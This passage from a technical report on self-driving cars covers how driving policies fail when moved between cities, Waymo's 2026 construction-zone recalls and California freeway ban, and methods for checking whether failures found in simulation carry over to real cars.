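Buildings and trees can't explain these failures, because the policy's input doesn't include them. The causes could instead be the shape of the roads, the traffic or the side of the road people drive on. In one example, a car trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on.

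Practice on the new city's roads helped a lot. Wang and colleagues had copies of the Boston policy drive among each other on simulated Singapore streets, without recordings of Singapore drivers. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on how closely they wanted it to resemble human driving. Practicing the same way on Boston streets helped much less in Singapore.

Other studies differ on how much it matters which side of the road cars drive on. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) left out one of four cities at a time when fine-tuning a planner. In open-loop tests, the benefit carried over almost completely between Boston, Pittsburgh and Las Vegas, but only partly to Singapore, where cars drive on the left. In *TerraZero* (2026), however, a policy that learned by practicing in simulation on maps of US cities had almost the same realism score in Singapore (0.747) as one whose training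 included Singapore (0.748). *TerraZero* concludes that the policy follows the local lanes instead of a fixed habit of keeping right. Learning from recordings of human drivers may encourage that habit, because in US recordings following the lane always means keeping right.

Removing a town from a model's training data does not always lower its score there. Löwens and colleagues removed CARLA's Town11 and Town13 from DrivoR's training data, and its success rate in those towns rose from 24.1% to 27.7%, about two more routes out of 55. DrivoR already performed poorly in CARLA, so its score had little room to fall. PlanT 2.0, which drives much better, lost about half its score in Town13 in a similar test.

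### Waymo and the construction zones

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 cases in which Waymo's driverless taxis entered freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure.

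The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo updated their software in June and resumed freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars drove into another construction zone on November 5, and that a day later a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused its driverless freeway rides in other states.

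Waymo's general safety record looks much better. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) repeats the figure. The two findings are compatible because the 82% is an average over all of Waymo's driving with passengers and no human driver, and a car that enters a closed lane without hurting anyone does not add to the injury count.

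The incidents show that altered surroundings can lead a deployed car to a wrong decision. The Waymo cars entered construction zones despite having cones or signs in front of them, unlike PlanT 2.0, which drove straight on when the cones were missing. Waymo attributes the entries to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error, and the second could be a perception error. The June update addressed both and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, so it could not have shown which error was responsible even if the incidents had stopped.

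In a matched pair, a car with the same software would approach the same stretch of freeway at the same speed and in the same traffic, with only the closure changed. The incidents took place on different roads, among different vehicles and with different software versions. The recall report also gives no count of the construction zones that Waymo's cars handled correctly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Seven entries in one region on one day suggest a repeatable fault more than seven unrelated accidents, but they may amount to little more than one piece of evidence if the cars encountered the same closure.

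The cause is somewhat clearer in another Waymo recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could slow down without stopping after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. Since the software had detected the water, the fault lay at least partly in its decision about how to respond.

### What a simulated flip can show about a real car

If a flip recurs when the tester repeats both routes, the tester can conclude that the change caused it, for that version of the policy in that simulator. The flip is also a good reason to test the same change on the road in a real car with the same policy. It does not show how often the real car would fail, because the tester chose the variants. The lack of a flip does not show that the real car is safe, either.

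Some flips are more likely than others to carry over to real roads. The safety margin that made Apollo treat an empty lane as blocked would have the same effect in a real car, provided the sensors located the cardboard boxes correctly. A result in which a car barely stays in its lane on a tight bend is less likely to carry over, because it depends on tyres and steering, which simulators model differently. PlanT 2.0's reliance on cones falls somewhere between these two cases, since a network trained on more varied real construction sites may not share it.

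Recordings from real cars can strengthen the evidence without putting anyone at risk. Bahari and colleagues took a step in this direction when they found real streets that resembled their bent roads. For a construction site, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a recording in which the car approached a closed lane.
2. Replay it unchanged and check that the software makes the same decision as it did on the road. If it doesn't, the replay is not a reliable baseline.
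3. Remove the cones from both the camera images and the lidar scans, but leave the sign and the closed lane. Also make a sham edit that redraws the cones as they were.
4. Compare the plans. If only the version without cones changes the decision, the cones are the likely cause.

This works only until the car would have left its recorded path. After that, the tester needs a simulator that can render the street from the new position. A company with many cars can also search its records for natural pairs, such as the same ramp on one night when it was open and another when it was closed. The traffic will differ within each pair, but those differences should largely average out over many ramps.

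A test track provides the most direct evidence, and cones and signs are easy to move. As in simulation, the tester should alternate between the two versions, here because the light and tyre temperature change. If the car passes all four runs on one version and fails all four on the other, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.03, so four runs of each are enough in that case.

To check whether the simulator can be trusted, the tester should record its predictions before the track test and include changes that it predicts will make no difference. Suppose the simulator predicts a flip for five pairs and no flip for another five. If four of the five predicted flips occur on the track and none of the other pairs flips, the p-value is just under 0.05. If the real car's decisions flip equally often in both groups, the simulator's predictions don't help the tester choose what to test on the road.
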